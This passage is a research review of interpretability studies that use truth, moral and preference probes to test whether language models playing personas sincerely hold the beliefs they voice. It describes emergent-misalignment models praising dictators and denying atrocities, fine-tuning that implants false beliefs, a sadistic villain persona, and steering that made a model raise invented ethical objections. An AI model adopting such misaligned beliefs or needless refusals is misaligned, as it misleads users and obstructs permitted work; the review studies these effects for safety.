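Sturgeon and colleagues included models with emergent misalignment to check that their instruments could detect a large change. Betley and colleagues described this effect, in which a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of prompts on other subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues used the medical advice. Their Llama model misbehaved in 6% of its open-ended answers, but the lift was still 0.28 on sentences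 that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them.

The figure for character training is the least certain of the three. Sturgeon and colleagues call it a lift in their main results but a gap between two categories elsewhere, and a gap would not be comparable with the other lifts. The gap also depends heavily on the scoring. On Llama it is 0.20 with a probe trained on the new model, 0.04 with the original model's probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but with 0 and 1 reset on the new model. They conclude that the low figure is a calibration problem. All three gaps are positive, so there is probably some movement, but its size is uncertain.

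### A large gap and a small lift

Sturgeon and colleagues' main measure for the role-play methods is the protection gap, which is the change in the average score of era-believed statements minus the change in the average score of era-false ones. At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for in-context facts. It was positive for every persona, with one exception under character training. These results seem at first to contradict the small lifts.

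These numbers are in raw score units, not on the scale from 0 to 1. The gap can be large even if no era-believed statement comes to look more true. At layer 30, fine-tuning lowered the average era-false score by 1.67 and the average era-believed score by 0.07. The difference, 1.60, is the protection gap, and it comes almost entirely from the drop in era-false scores. Scores fell in every category, including statements that are true and that the persona would have accepted. Fine-tuning the model to play Darwin therefore protected era-believed claims, such as the existence of the aether, from a general drop but didn't raise their scores.

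The lift can still be slightly positive when the raw score falls, because the averages that define 0 and 1 may fall too. In an invented example, false statements average −4 before training, true ones average 6 and the aether claim scores −0.2, so its calibrated score is 3.8/10 = 0.38. After training, the averages are −5 and 5 and the aether claim scores −0.7, so its calibrated score is 4.3/10 = 0.43. The raw score has fallen by 0.5, but the lift is 0.05.

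The 0.43 in this example matches the actual average for era-believed statements after fine-tuning. Statements that were true and accepted in the period averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning raised the era-believed average by 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38, well above the 0 for ordinary falsehoods. Even with no persona, the probe separates era-believed statements from true ones less clearly than it separates ordinary falsehoods such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

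On Llama, much of the gap seems to come from a general historical flavour in the conversation rather than from the particular character. At layer 30, the gap was 0.88 with 32 facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the other personas, and about 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

A model that had fully taken on Darwin's worldview should also score continental drift lower than other true claims. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant sign of this under the lighter methods, although they report in their summary that character training did lower the scores of such claims on Llama. They suggest that it may be easier to evoke what a persona believes than what it rejects.

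### Challenging the claim and reasoning from it

Probe scores alone can't establish how firmly a model is committed to a claim, so Sturgeon and colleagues added two behavioural tests. They adapted the tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studied how deeply a model accepts false facts that researchers implant in it.

Both tests begin with a prefill that states the false claim in the first person. In the challenge test, the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judges whether the answer defends the claim, retracts it, hedges or makes no sense. In the onward-reasoning test, the user asks a question that doesn't repeat the claim but whose answer depends on it. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and a suitable question would be about safety rules in a commercial bakery.

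| Method (Llama 3.3 70B) | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (two categories) | 56% (all 13 categories) | 82% (all 13 categories) |

Sturgeon and colleagues give the rates for system prompts and in-context facts only in charts. They report that models defend era-believed claims more often with deeper methods, while the rate for matched era-false claims stays near zero.

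The fine-tuned Darwin usually backs down without leaving the role. When challenged after asserting that the aether carries light, it answers, "I confess I am no physicist", and regrets having spoken with such certainty. Darwin's system prompt asks for modesty, which may explain part of this. But the fine-tuned personas defended true statements 65% of the time, so backing down depends on the claim's content as well as the character's style.

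The misaligned model's answers are harder to interpret. It defended false claims at high rates in every category, including obvious errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". Sturgeon and colleagues therefore treat the challenge test as a measure of commitment to whatever the model has just asserted. A general tendency to defend its answers doesn't fully explain the results, because in the same comparison the model defended falsehoods 55% of the time and ordinary truths only 35% of the time.

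The bottom row of the table also combines figures for different sets of sentences. The 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories, across which the average lift is only about 0.11. That is close to the figure for character training, although the statements differ. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from character training much more clearly on sentences about historical atrocities than on false claims in general.

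The probe's readings also don't always match the model's behaviour. To control for the amount of training, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 7,049 in-character examples of Ada Lovelace, as many as they had used for emergent misalignment. The probe lift was 0.17, higher than for Open Character Training, but the model defended Lovelace's false beliefs only 3% of the time. This test covered only one persona, and a version with 4,000 examples had a lift of −0.03, so the 0.17 may partly be noise. The result is still a reason not to infer commitment from a small lift.

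For individual statements, the probe score is modestly correlated with whether the model defends the claim. Among the fine-tuned personas, the model defended about 7% of statements whose score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The average correlation within a persona was 0.21, so the score explains roughly 4% of the variation in whether the model defends a claim. This correlation could arise simply because more plausible claims get higher scores and are easier to defend. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the change in each statement's score during training, which removes its fixed plausibility, and the correlation was still 0.15. For emergent misalignment, they found no such correlation within categories.

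### Moral sentences scored by a factual probe

Half of the sentences behind the lift of 0.28 make false factual claims that deny historical atrocities, for instance that the Holocaust was invented. The other half praise those responsible for atrocities. One calls Adolf Hitler "a visionary leader" who brought greatness to Germany, and another says that Joseph Stalin's firm hand justified the elimination of his enemies. Such praise is at least partly a moral judgment, but the probe that scored it was trained only on factual statements. The lift was nearly the same for praise (0.27) as for denial (0.29).

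The word "false" also has a different sense here. A model wrote each pair of sentences, with instructions to make the aligned stance the true sentence and the misaligned stance the false one. "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally acceptable" is false in this dataset because an aligned model should reject it, whereas the claim that Denver is in Vietnam is false as a matter of geographical fact.

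These results support only a fairly limited conclusion. After training on bad medical advice, the model's activations for praise of dictators lie further towards the true end of a direction learned from factual statements. The change extends far beyond medicine, and retraining the probe didn't create it, because the original model's probe gives an even larger lift of 0.56.

The probe's result doesn't show that the model has come to approve of Hitler or Stalin, because praise of this kind also contains factual claims. The dataset's sentence about Mao Zedong, for example, includes the claim that his campaigns created a prosperous China "without significant cost", which is false on any moral view. The probe could be detecting a change in how the model represents the death toll, without any change in whether it represents Mao as admirable.

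Sentences with less historical content moved less. A set of moral controls that includes the sentence about torturing animals rose by 0.05, and a set endorsing violence, which includes the claim that genocide can be justified, rose by 0.03. Sentences recommending betrayal, such as breaking promises to friends when keeping them is inconvenient, rose by 0.13. If emergent misalignment had reversed the model's moral judgments and the probe could detect that, the sentences about torture and genocide should have moved about as much as the praise of dictators. Either those judgments changed little or a factual probe detects them poorly, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

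Other work on the same Llama model suggests that a factual probe does pick up something in moral language. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and what they call ethical truth. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But their ethical examples describe conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information", and the labels record whether people generally recognise that conduct as ethical. The probe might be detecting a sense of correctness common to facts and morals, or general approval. It has not been tested on explicit verdicts about contested questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

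### Does the probe measure belief in the role?

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading claims while playing Darwin rather than making them, which weakens the link to sincerity. Von Klinski and colleagues probe the model's own answers under personas that deny established facts. Slocum and colleagues also put the statement in the model's own turn. Sturgeon and colleagues write that rescoring their own data this way makes no significant difference, but the appendix they cite covers a different check, on probes retrained after fine-tuning. The behavioural tests help somewhat, because in them the model itself makes the false claim.

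The probe may also be tracking plausibility. "The aether transmits light" is a sentence one would expect in a conversation with a Victorian naturalist, so its score might stay high for that reason alone. Marks and Tegmark's checks against plausibility did not involve personas. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that a separate probe, trained to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements, has a direction nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's. The truth probe is therefore not just measuring what the persona would say. It could still be partly sensitive to coherence or likelihood, which they accept as a limitation.

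A persona prompt may also disturb the probe itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that merely instructing a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction. The probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified nearly all negated sentences. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether their probe, trained on plain text, still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format. On Llama it did so only in the deeper layers and fell to chance in the shallow ones, which is one reason they read the deeper layers.

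Ying and colleagues report a more troubling case. They paired true and false statements with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and counted the true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that followed literal truth regardless of the prompt should have had an AUROC far below 0.5 on these reversed labels. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored around 0.55, which suggests that the prompt blurred even the distinction between true and false. These probes did no better on sycophantic lies. But a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so the activations did contain the information.

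Slocum and colleagues also tested system prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and got nearly the opposite result to Sturgeon and colleagues. They had Claude write 20 prompts, each designed to be as convincing as possible about a false fact, and used the most effective one. A standard truth probe then mostly classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. However, the model often gave up the claim when another model argued against it. The two results may differ because the Darwin prompt only specifies who is speaking and when, while Slocum and colleagues' prompts were written to convince the model that the world really is different. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that representations of truth can flip during a conversation. A low probe score under a persona prompt is therefore some evidence that the model is performing, but a high score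 doesn't necessarily mean that it will keep to the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues leave normative beliefs to future work.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. A model that stays in character will defend the aether when challenged and calculate with it if asked. Open Character Training's 62% defence rate could therefore come from more persistent role-play. The post suggests testing with harmful beliefs, because a model may refuse to role-play those. This would slightly strengthen the results for emergent misalignment, but misalignment training may itself make a model more willing to play a harmful role.

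A belief may also guide a model's behaviour and still be tied to one persona. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes some claim even though the claim is false. The model then acted on the claim only when its system prompt identified it as Qwen3. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their fine-tuned and character-trained models with the persona's system prompt, so their main results don't show whether the models would keep Darwin's beliefs without it.

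## Reading moral judgments while a model plays a role

When Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama play historical figures, the role barely raised the probe scores of falsehoods those figures would have believed. If role-play changes moral judgments just as little, a probe could help identify a performance. Suppose an evaluative probe assigns a score of −3 to secretly reading a partner's messages, and a user then asks the model to write a jealous husband who sees nothing wrong with it. The score should remain near −3 if it still reflects the default Assistant's judgment, but rise above zero if it reflects the husband's. In the second case, the probe could not distinguish the husband's claim from a sincere one.

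When a model plays a role, its moral judgments might keep their default reading, as facts would, or follow the persona, as preferences would. A model can write Aristotle's lines without changing how it represents astronomy, because the Earth orbits the Sun whoever is speaking. But preferences differ between characters, and a model probably needs some representation of what a character wants to write that character's next line. Both outcomes are plausible for moral judgments because moral claims are phrased like factual claims but vary between people as preferences do.

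### What a "moral direction" may encode

Several groups have found directions in activations that they call moral, but the directions don't all encode the same property. A direction may encode whether a text has moral content at all, how the model judges the act, or whether the model agrees with the sentence. These properties come apart even in simple cases. For a model that disapproves of reading a partner's messages, they would be:

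| Sentence | Moral content | Judgment of the act | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reading your partner's messages in secret is wrong." | Yes | Bad | Agrees |
| "Reading your partner's messages in secret is fine." | Yes | Bad | Disagrees |
| "Returning a lost wallet is right." | Yes | Good | Agrees |
| "Meat contains iron." | No | None | Agrees |

Much of the work on moral content uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one probe per category on small base models to separate sentences that raise the concern from neutral sentences of similar length and topic. The six probes' directions point partly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set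 of non-moral concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. But a text can have moral content without containing a verdict, and Reblitz-Richardson calls detecting such content "a low bar". For example, one of the study's sentences describes a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, and it counts as moral content whether or not the nurse was right.

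In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models. They took the average activation for scenarios involving one moral foundation and subtracted the average for other kinds of scenario, including breaches of mere convention. The resulting vector distinguishes a case of cruelty from a case of disloyalty, and steering along it shifts the model's behaviour on that foundation. The vector identifies the type of moral concern but does not indicate whether the model condemns the act.

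Models also seem to represent moral content largely independently of who is speaking. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares texts in an assistant's voice with matched texts in a neutral voice. A probe distinguishes the two voices with about 94% accuracy, and the direction between them is nearly perpendicular to the moral-foundation directions, with an average cosine of 0.085 in the instruction-tuned model. Voice and moral content still overlap somewhat, because the voice direction has a projection of 0.51 on a three-dimensional space fitted to moral content.

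In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) counted neurons whose automatically generated descriptions mention ethics. These made up about 5% of the neurons listed for role-playing scenarios and about 5% of those listed for trolley problems. A model playing a villain may therefore represent morality as prominently as usual, but the counts don't show whether the moral judgment it represents is its own or the villain's.

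Directions for good and bad are closer to a judgment, though they may not be specifically moral. *Value Entanglement* (2026) derives separate vectors for moral, grammatical and economic value by subtracting average activations. The moral vector's scores correlate with human ratings of how moral an act is, but the paper reports that some models conflate these kinds of value. A probe that mixes them might give a sentence a low score because it is cruel, badly written or about cheap shoes. The experimenter can check for this by scoring sentences that have no moral content but vary in grammar or price.

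### One axis for approval and agreement

A model's judgment of an act is harder to separate from its agreement with a sentence. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and had it answer A for support or B for opposition. They recorded the activations at the last token of 134 prompts, chosen to roughly balance support and opposition. They then used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the axis along which the activations varied most. At layer 28 this axis accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position on it correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice.

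They then asked the model whether simple claims about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong, and found the main axis for those answers in the same way. The alphabet claims' positions on the two axes had a correlation of 0.995. A third axis, from a task in which the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, gave a correlation of 0.964. Lu and colleagues named the first axis the Valence-Assent Axis because it tracks both what the model treats as good and what it accepts as true.

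The figure of 0.995 is the correlation between the scores of one set of statements on two axes, and the axes themselves have a similarity of only 0.64. Scores on different axes can correlate this strongly when the activations lie close to a single line. For example, activations at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1) score 1, 2 and −1 along the direction (1, 0), and 2, 4 and −2 along (1, 1). These scores correlate perfectly even though the directions are 45 degrees apart. The alphabet task has only two answers, so its activations may well vary mainly along one line. The correlation therefore shows that an axis learned from values separates "right" from "wrong" answers about the alphabet, but it doesn't show that the model represents value and truth as the same thing. Across the eight models in the study, the correlation ranged from 0.741 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.999 in the smallest Qwen model.

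Steering provides stronger evidence that the two are connected. Steering Qwen along the axis made it more supportive of the value statements and more positive about news headlines. It also shifted the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". On factual questions, steering changed the model's answer and often its reasoning. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it justified this by writing that "i" comes before "h".

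A high score on such an axis is therefore ambiguous as a test of sincerity. If the jealous husband says "Reading her messages is fine" and the score is high, the model may represent the act as good, or it may only be about to agree with the sentence. The pair of sentences that separates a cognitivist's probe from an expressivist's also helps distinguish these two cases, because only a score for agreement should reverse when "is fine" changes to "is wrong".

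The axis also seems to be closely tied to the model's upcoming answer. In the alphabet task, it predicted the model's own answers better than the correct answers in seven of the eight models. Gemma-2 9B was right only about half the time, and the axis predicted its own answers with an AUROC of 1.00 and the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.71. If a role changes what the model is about to say, the score would presumably change too. This is an extrapolation, because Lu and colleagues' tasks involve no personas, but an experiment on a different model gives it some support.

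### A reading that flips on opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted what they call an "ethics" dimension in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions about ethics, each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", with nothing else in the context. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer to tell ethical answers from unethical ones. Supplying both answers let them measure how the model represents an answer it would never choose. They did the same with factual questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"

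They summarise the result as a margin, which adds up the following difference over all questions:

score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer

In an invented example with one question, the ethical answer scores 4 and the unethical one −3, so the margin is 7. If the scores later become −2 and 1, the margin is −3, and the unethical answer now falls on the ethical side of the dimension.

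The experimenters then put a short conversation before the test questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one in which the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The factual margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The ethics margin also became negative. The same thing happened in Qwen3 14B, although its results were noisier and it answered only 73 to 78% of the ethics questions correctly even without the conversation.

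A silly game probably did not reverse Gemma's moral views. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the dimension may instead track which answer the model represents as expected. Post-training rewards ethical and accurate answers, so the expected answer and the ethical answer are nearly always the same in ordinary conversation, and a probe trained on such conversation could learn to detect either. On opposite day, the two answers differ. Gemma's behaviour changed along with the probe's readings, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%. Because every answer on opposite day is performative, a probe for the expected answer would always agree with the performance.

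Lampinen and colleagues looked for a more robust dimension for factual questions by adding opposite-day versions to the training data and keeping the labels tied to the facts. A direction that followed the expected answer rather than the facts would then get half of the training examples wrong. They tested the new dimension on two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, so they replayed both as if it had.

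The margin between factual and non-factual answers stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. By the end, non-factual answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" scored higher on the dimension than factual ones. Qualia are subjective experiences, and Lampinen and colleagues count "no" as the factual answer. They included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less disputable. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy was still 95% on general questions but had fallen from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. Results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

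When the experimenters added an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the chakra conversation and the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved part of the way back. They also report that it swings back and forth when the model argues both sides of a question. Reading or writing fiction had a much weaker effect. The margins hardly moved after the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious. The margins seem to depend more on whether the model has been speaking in the role than on whether the idea is present in the context.

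These results weaken the simple contrast between stable facts and changeable preferences. Playing Darwin under a system prompt left factual scores mostly unchanged, but several turns of speaking as a self-proclaimed god reversed them for the relevant topic. Another difference between the studies is that Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's turn, where the role more directly affects what should come next.

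Lampinen and colleagues fitted the robust dimension only for factual questions. They didn't train an ethics dimension on opposite-day examples or track one through the longer conversations, so the expected-answer explanation could still account for the flip in the ethics margin. An experimenter could repeat their procedure with moral questions, using the default stance as the label instead of established fact. The factual results suggest that this would remove the effect of the game but wouldn't guarantee a stable reading in longer role-play.

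### Preferences that change with the persona

If moral judgments resemble preferences, the best comparison is a study of preferences themselves. Oscar Gilg and three colleagues provide one in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, mostly on Gemma-3-27B. They build what they call a preference vector in four steps:

1. They show the model two tasks at a time, drawn from a pool of 6,000, and record which one it chooses to complete. The tasks include maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests.
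2. They give each task a utility, a number fitted so that differences in utility predict the choices. In the model they use, a task one unit above another wins about 84% of the time.
3. They show the model each task on its own and record the activations at the token that ends the user's turn.
4. They fit a linear probe that predicts the utilities from those activations. The probe's weights are the preference vector.

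Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of tasks outside its training data, and at 0.83 when the training data excluded whole topics. No stage used a persona prompt.

A probe could predict the utilities well without detecting preference. Maths problems have high utilities, so a probe that recognises maths would make many correct predictions. Gilg and colleagues therefore measured how well content alone predicts the utilities, by training a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers describing its content. The probe trained on Gemma's own activations predicted the utilities better than this baseline.

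The clearest test of a persona used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless task on the same topic. For each task, the experimenters prefilled a reply that carried it out and read the probe at the end of the reply. Under the default Assistant, the harmful replies scored 4.52 below the harmless ones on average. The experimenters then told the model that it was Damien Kross, who feels "genuine pleasure when people suffer". With the same tasks and replies, the harmful replies now scored 1.15 above the harmless ones. For the encoder baseline, the difference moved from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative, so recognising a villainous prompt in the text was not enough to reverse the sign.

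This is the pattern one would expect if the model's evaluation followed the character, but the sign changed only in Gemma and only at the end of the prefilled reply. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank towards zero without reversing at the end of the user's turn in Gemma and at both positions in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. A control persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience, also narrowed the gap. So part of the shift under the evil persona may come from having any elaborate persona in the prompt.

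Smaller changes in preference gave more consistent results. Telling the model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" changed how often it chose tasks about cheese, and the change in the probe's scores correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in a final sentence about the person's interests. On Gemma, the probe ranked the task matching that interest first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

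The preference vector, a probe trained on choices, also supports Lu and colleagues' finding that evaluation and truth are entangled. In Gemma, true statements scored on average 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the experimenters told the model it was a compulsive liar who finds accuracy disgusting, the difference became −1.84. An evaluative probe can therefore reverse on factual statements because the character dislikes accuracy, without any change in what the model represents as true.

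Gilg and colleagues also tested political opinions, which are closer to contested moral claims. They converted survey questions into first-person statements and gave each model a Democratic or a Republican persona. In Qwen, the probe scored the statements of whichever party the persona belonged to higher. In Gemma, it scored Democratic statements much higher under the Democratic persona, but scored the two parties' statements about the same under the Republican one.

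### Does each persona have its own preference vector?

A score that changes with the persona could still be a distorted reading of the Assistant's preferences. To test this, Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of seven personas on Gemma: the Assistant, Damien Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They then applied the Assistant's probe to the activations under each of the other six.

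Damien Kross is the most informative case because his preferences correlate negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). If a probe trained on the Assistant still tracked the Assistant's preferences perfectly, its predictions would correlate at −0.15 with his preferences. The actual correlation was +0.24. In all 42 ordered pairs of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the similarity of their preferences would imply. The personas evidently share some of the mechanisms that represent preferences. But 0.24 is a weak correlation, and the average across all pairs was about 0.44, well below what a probe achieves on the persona it was trained on.

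The result for the evil character also seems to depend on the method. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, the default probe's correlation for a sadist also named Damien Kross was −0.16. A probe trained on a different villain reached 0.68 on the same sadist. The earlier report used a different set of tasks and read a slightly different token and layer. The change of sign between the two reports is a good reason not to rely heavily on the +0.24.

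Steering showed that the vector can influence choices as well as predict them. The experimenters added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they moved from strong negative to strong positive steering, the default Assistant's rate of choosing the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%. Across the other six personas, the vector trained on the Assistant raised the rate from about 5% to 95%. Steering could even make Damien Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one. This counts against the idea that the vector only represents obedience to the persona prompt, because increasing obedience would have pushed him towards the harmful task whichever task they steered.

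The steering vector's effect on open-ended answers depended on the character. On a judge's scale that starts at 1, steering raised the evilness of Damien Kross's replies from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the Assistant's at about 1. Without steering, the model didn't always adopt the Damien Kross persona. When asked what makes a meaningful life, it declined to play a sadist and wrote about connection, growth and purpose. A researcher who uses a persona prompt and finds a score like the default Assistant's should therefore check that the model adopted the persona.

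It is less clear whether any of this concerns morality. The slacker dislikes long proofs without thinking them wrong, and the preference vector would still score them low. But steering with the vector does affect some morally relevant behaviour. In one scenario, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Positive steering on the incriminating passage suppressed the model's usual ethical warning. Negative steering on harmless versions of these scenarios led the model to raise invented ethical problems 49% of the time. In practice, the vector overlaps with moral evaluation, but a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether the model treats something as wrong or as tedious.

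Two of the study's negative results limit what we can conclude from the steering experiments. Deleting the preference vector from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the model evidently has other ways to reach the same choice. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences slightly better than on Gemma, but steering with it had almost no effect.

The shared machinery may also be specific to personas that come from a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist and applied the default Assistant's probe to its activations. The correlation with the sadist's preferences was −0.10, and the reverse test gave +0.05. Probes trained and tested on the same character reached 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, so each character's preferences were readable, but not with the other character's probe. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect.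 On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the similarity baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters, including a misaligned one. For a heavily retrained persona, then, a default probe may no longer measure either the Assistant's preferences or the character's.

### A direct test with political personas

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) have come closest so far to testing moral judgments directly. They trained morality probes on a model without a persona and then read them while the model had a political one. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the system prompts were as short as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican".

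The training data consisted of matched pairs of first-person descriptions of actions. In one pair, the speaker tells a supervisor that they are too sick to work, which is true in one version and a lie in the other. The experimenters chose uncontroversial pairs covering 20 topics. Because the sentences describe actions without calling them right or wrong, the probe has to detect something about the act rather than agreement with a moral claim.

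They built the probe in three ways, since any single method might have learned a confounder. One was a logistic regression on all the activations. Another used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many parts that are easier to interpret. The third combined the model's representations of chosen words, such as "ethical" and "virtuous" on one side and "immoral" and "wicked" on the other.

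On new uncontroversial actions, all three probes were about 99% accurate without a persona and remained highly accurate under both political personas. The experimenters then applied the probes to 300 actions on 30 disputed topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. The actions came in opposing pairs, one that liberals would be expected to endorse and one that conservatives would. The sentences and probes were the same under both personas. For the conservative actions, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative persona.

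The conservative persona moved the scores for liberal actions the opposite way, towards "unacceptable". Without a persona, the probes scored nearly all of these actions as acceptable, which fits the model's tendency to endorse liberal positions by default. The persona prompt can't have only shifted the probe's zero point, as chat formatting can, because that would have moved all the scores in the same direction. Resetting the threshold therefore wouldn't restore the default reading.

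Kozlowski and colleagues trace the change to a wider reorganisation of the model's concepts. They placed 9,493 common words on one axis from liberal to conservative and another from good to bad. Without a persona, words' positions on the two axes were unrelated (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (r = 0.75), and under the conservative persona the same held for words closer to "conservative" (r = 0.79). Eight models from four families changed similarly, and the changes resembled the differences between simple word models trained on liberal and on conservative texts. The persona seems to alter what the model associates with goodness, and a direction trained before that change can give a different result after it.

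The disputed actions support the prediction that moral judgments follow the persona. The uncontroversial ones can't be used to test this prediction against the opposite one. Liberals and conservatives agree that it is wrong to lie to a supervisor about being sick, so the score should stay the same whether it reflects the default Assistant's judgment or the character's. Testing the predictions on such an action requires a character who approves of it, as Damien Kross would. Gilg and colleagues' harmful tasks come closest to that test. On those tasks, the evaluation reversed at one position in Gemma and only weakened elsewhere.

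Kozlowski and colleagues found that factual judgments on disputed topics also changed with the persona. Their truth probes gave claims popular with conservatives, on subjects such as election fraud and the COVID-19 pandemic, a higher probability of being true under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, though they still rated many of these claims false under both. In its answers, the model rarely denied that climate change is real, even as a conservative. The probes stayed accurate on uncontroversial facts, except that one of the three fell from 97% to 88%. Whether a judgment changes with the persona may therefore depend more on whether people disagree about it than on whether it is moral or factual. If so, the judgment on "Eating meat is wrong" would change with the persona, while the judgment on "Torturing animals for fun is wrong" would change only with a much more extreme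 character.

The expected-answer explanation also applies here, because the probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied. A model told to respond as a conservative is presumably preparing to approve of an action that conservatives endorse, and a probe trained on the default Assistant could have learned to detect upcoming approval. The experiment shows what happens to the probes' moral readings when the model adopts a role, but it doesn't compare sincere assertions with performed ones, because the model hadn't asserted anything yet.

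### Could the default judgment survive alongside the persona's?

Each of these probes reads one direction at a time. Even if the score in that direction follows the character's judgment, the default Assistant's judgment could still be present in another direction.

In one analysis, Gilg and colleagues found no sign that the Assistant's preferences lie beneath those of all the other personas. The Assistant's preferences might show through whichever persona is active if personas were, as some writers describe them, masks worn by a single underlying agent. The researchers applied probes trained on one persona to another, removed what those two personas' own preferences could explain, and checked whose preferences the remaining predictions resembled. The Assistant came second, behind the mathematician and statistically level with Aura and the strategist. The probes' predictions leaned far more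 towards the persona they were trained on than towards the Assistant.

That analysis used probes trained to predict what the active persona wants, which are poorly suited to finding a second set of preferences. A better approach would be to record activations under many personas, train a probe to predict the model's default stance even when the character holds the opposite view, and test it on acts and a persona that were not in the training data. This would apply the procedure behind Lampinen and colleagues' robust factuality dimension to moral questions and a wider range of roles. Kozlowski and colleagues do not rule out a classifier that works across personas.

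If a probe can predict the model's default stance on an act while the model plays a character, there are two possible explanations. The model might retain its own judgment of the act, or it might represent how people generally regard it. Portraying a villain well requires the latter anyway, since a villain who boasts of breaking a rule has to know the rule. Testing acts on which the default stance differs from majority opinion would help to tell these explanations apart, because a probe for common opinion would predict the wrong answer.

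## Detecting whether the model is speaking as its default Assistant

Moral probes are limited as tests of sincerity because their readings may follow the character a model is playing, as Gemma's preference vector sometimes did when the model played a sadist. An experimenter could instead check whether the activations show if the default Assistant or some other character is speaking. If they do, they might separate claims made in the model's own voice from performative ones without measuring the model's moral judgments.

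### The Assistant Axis

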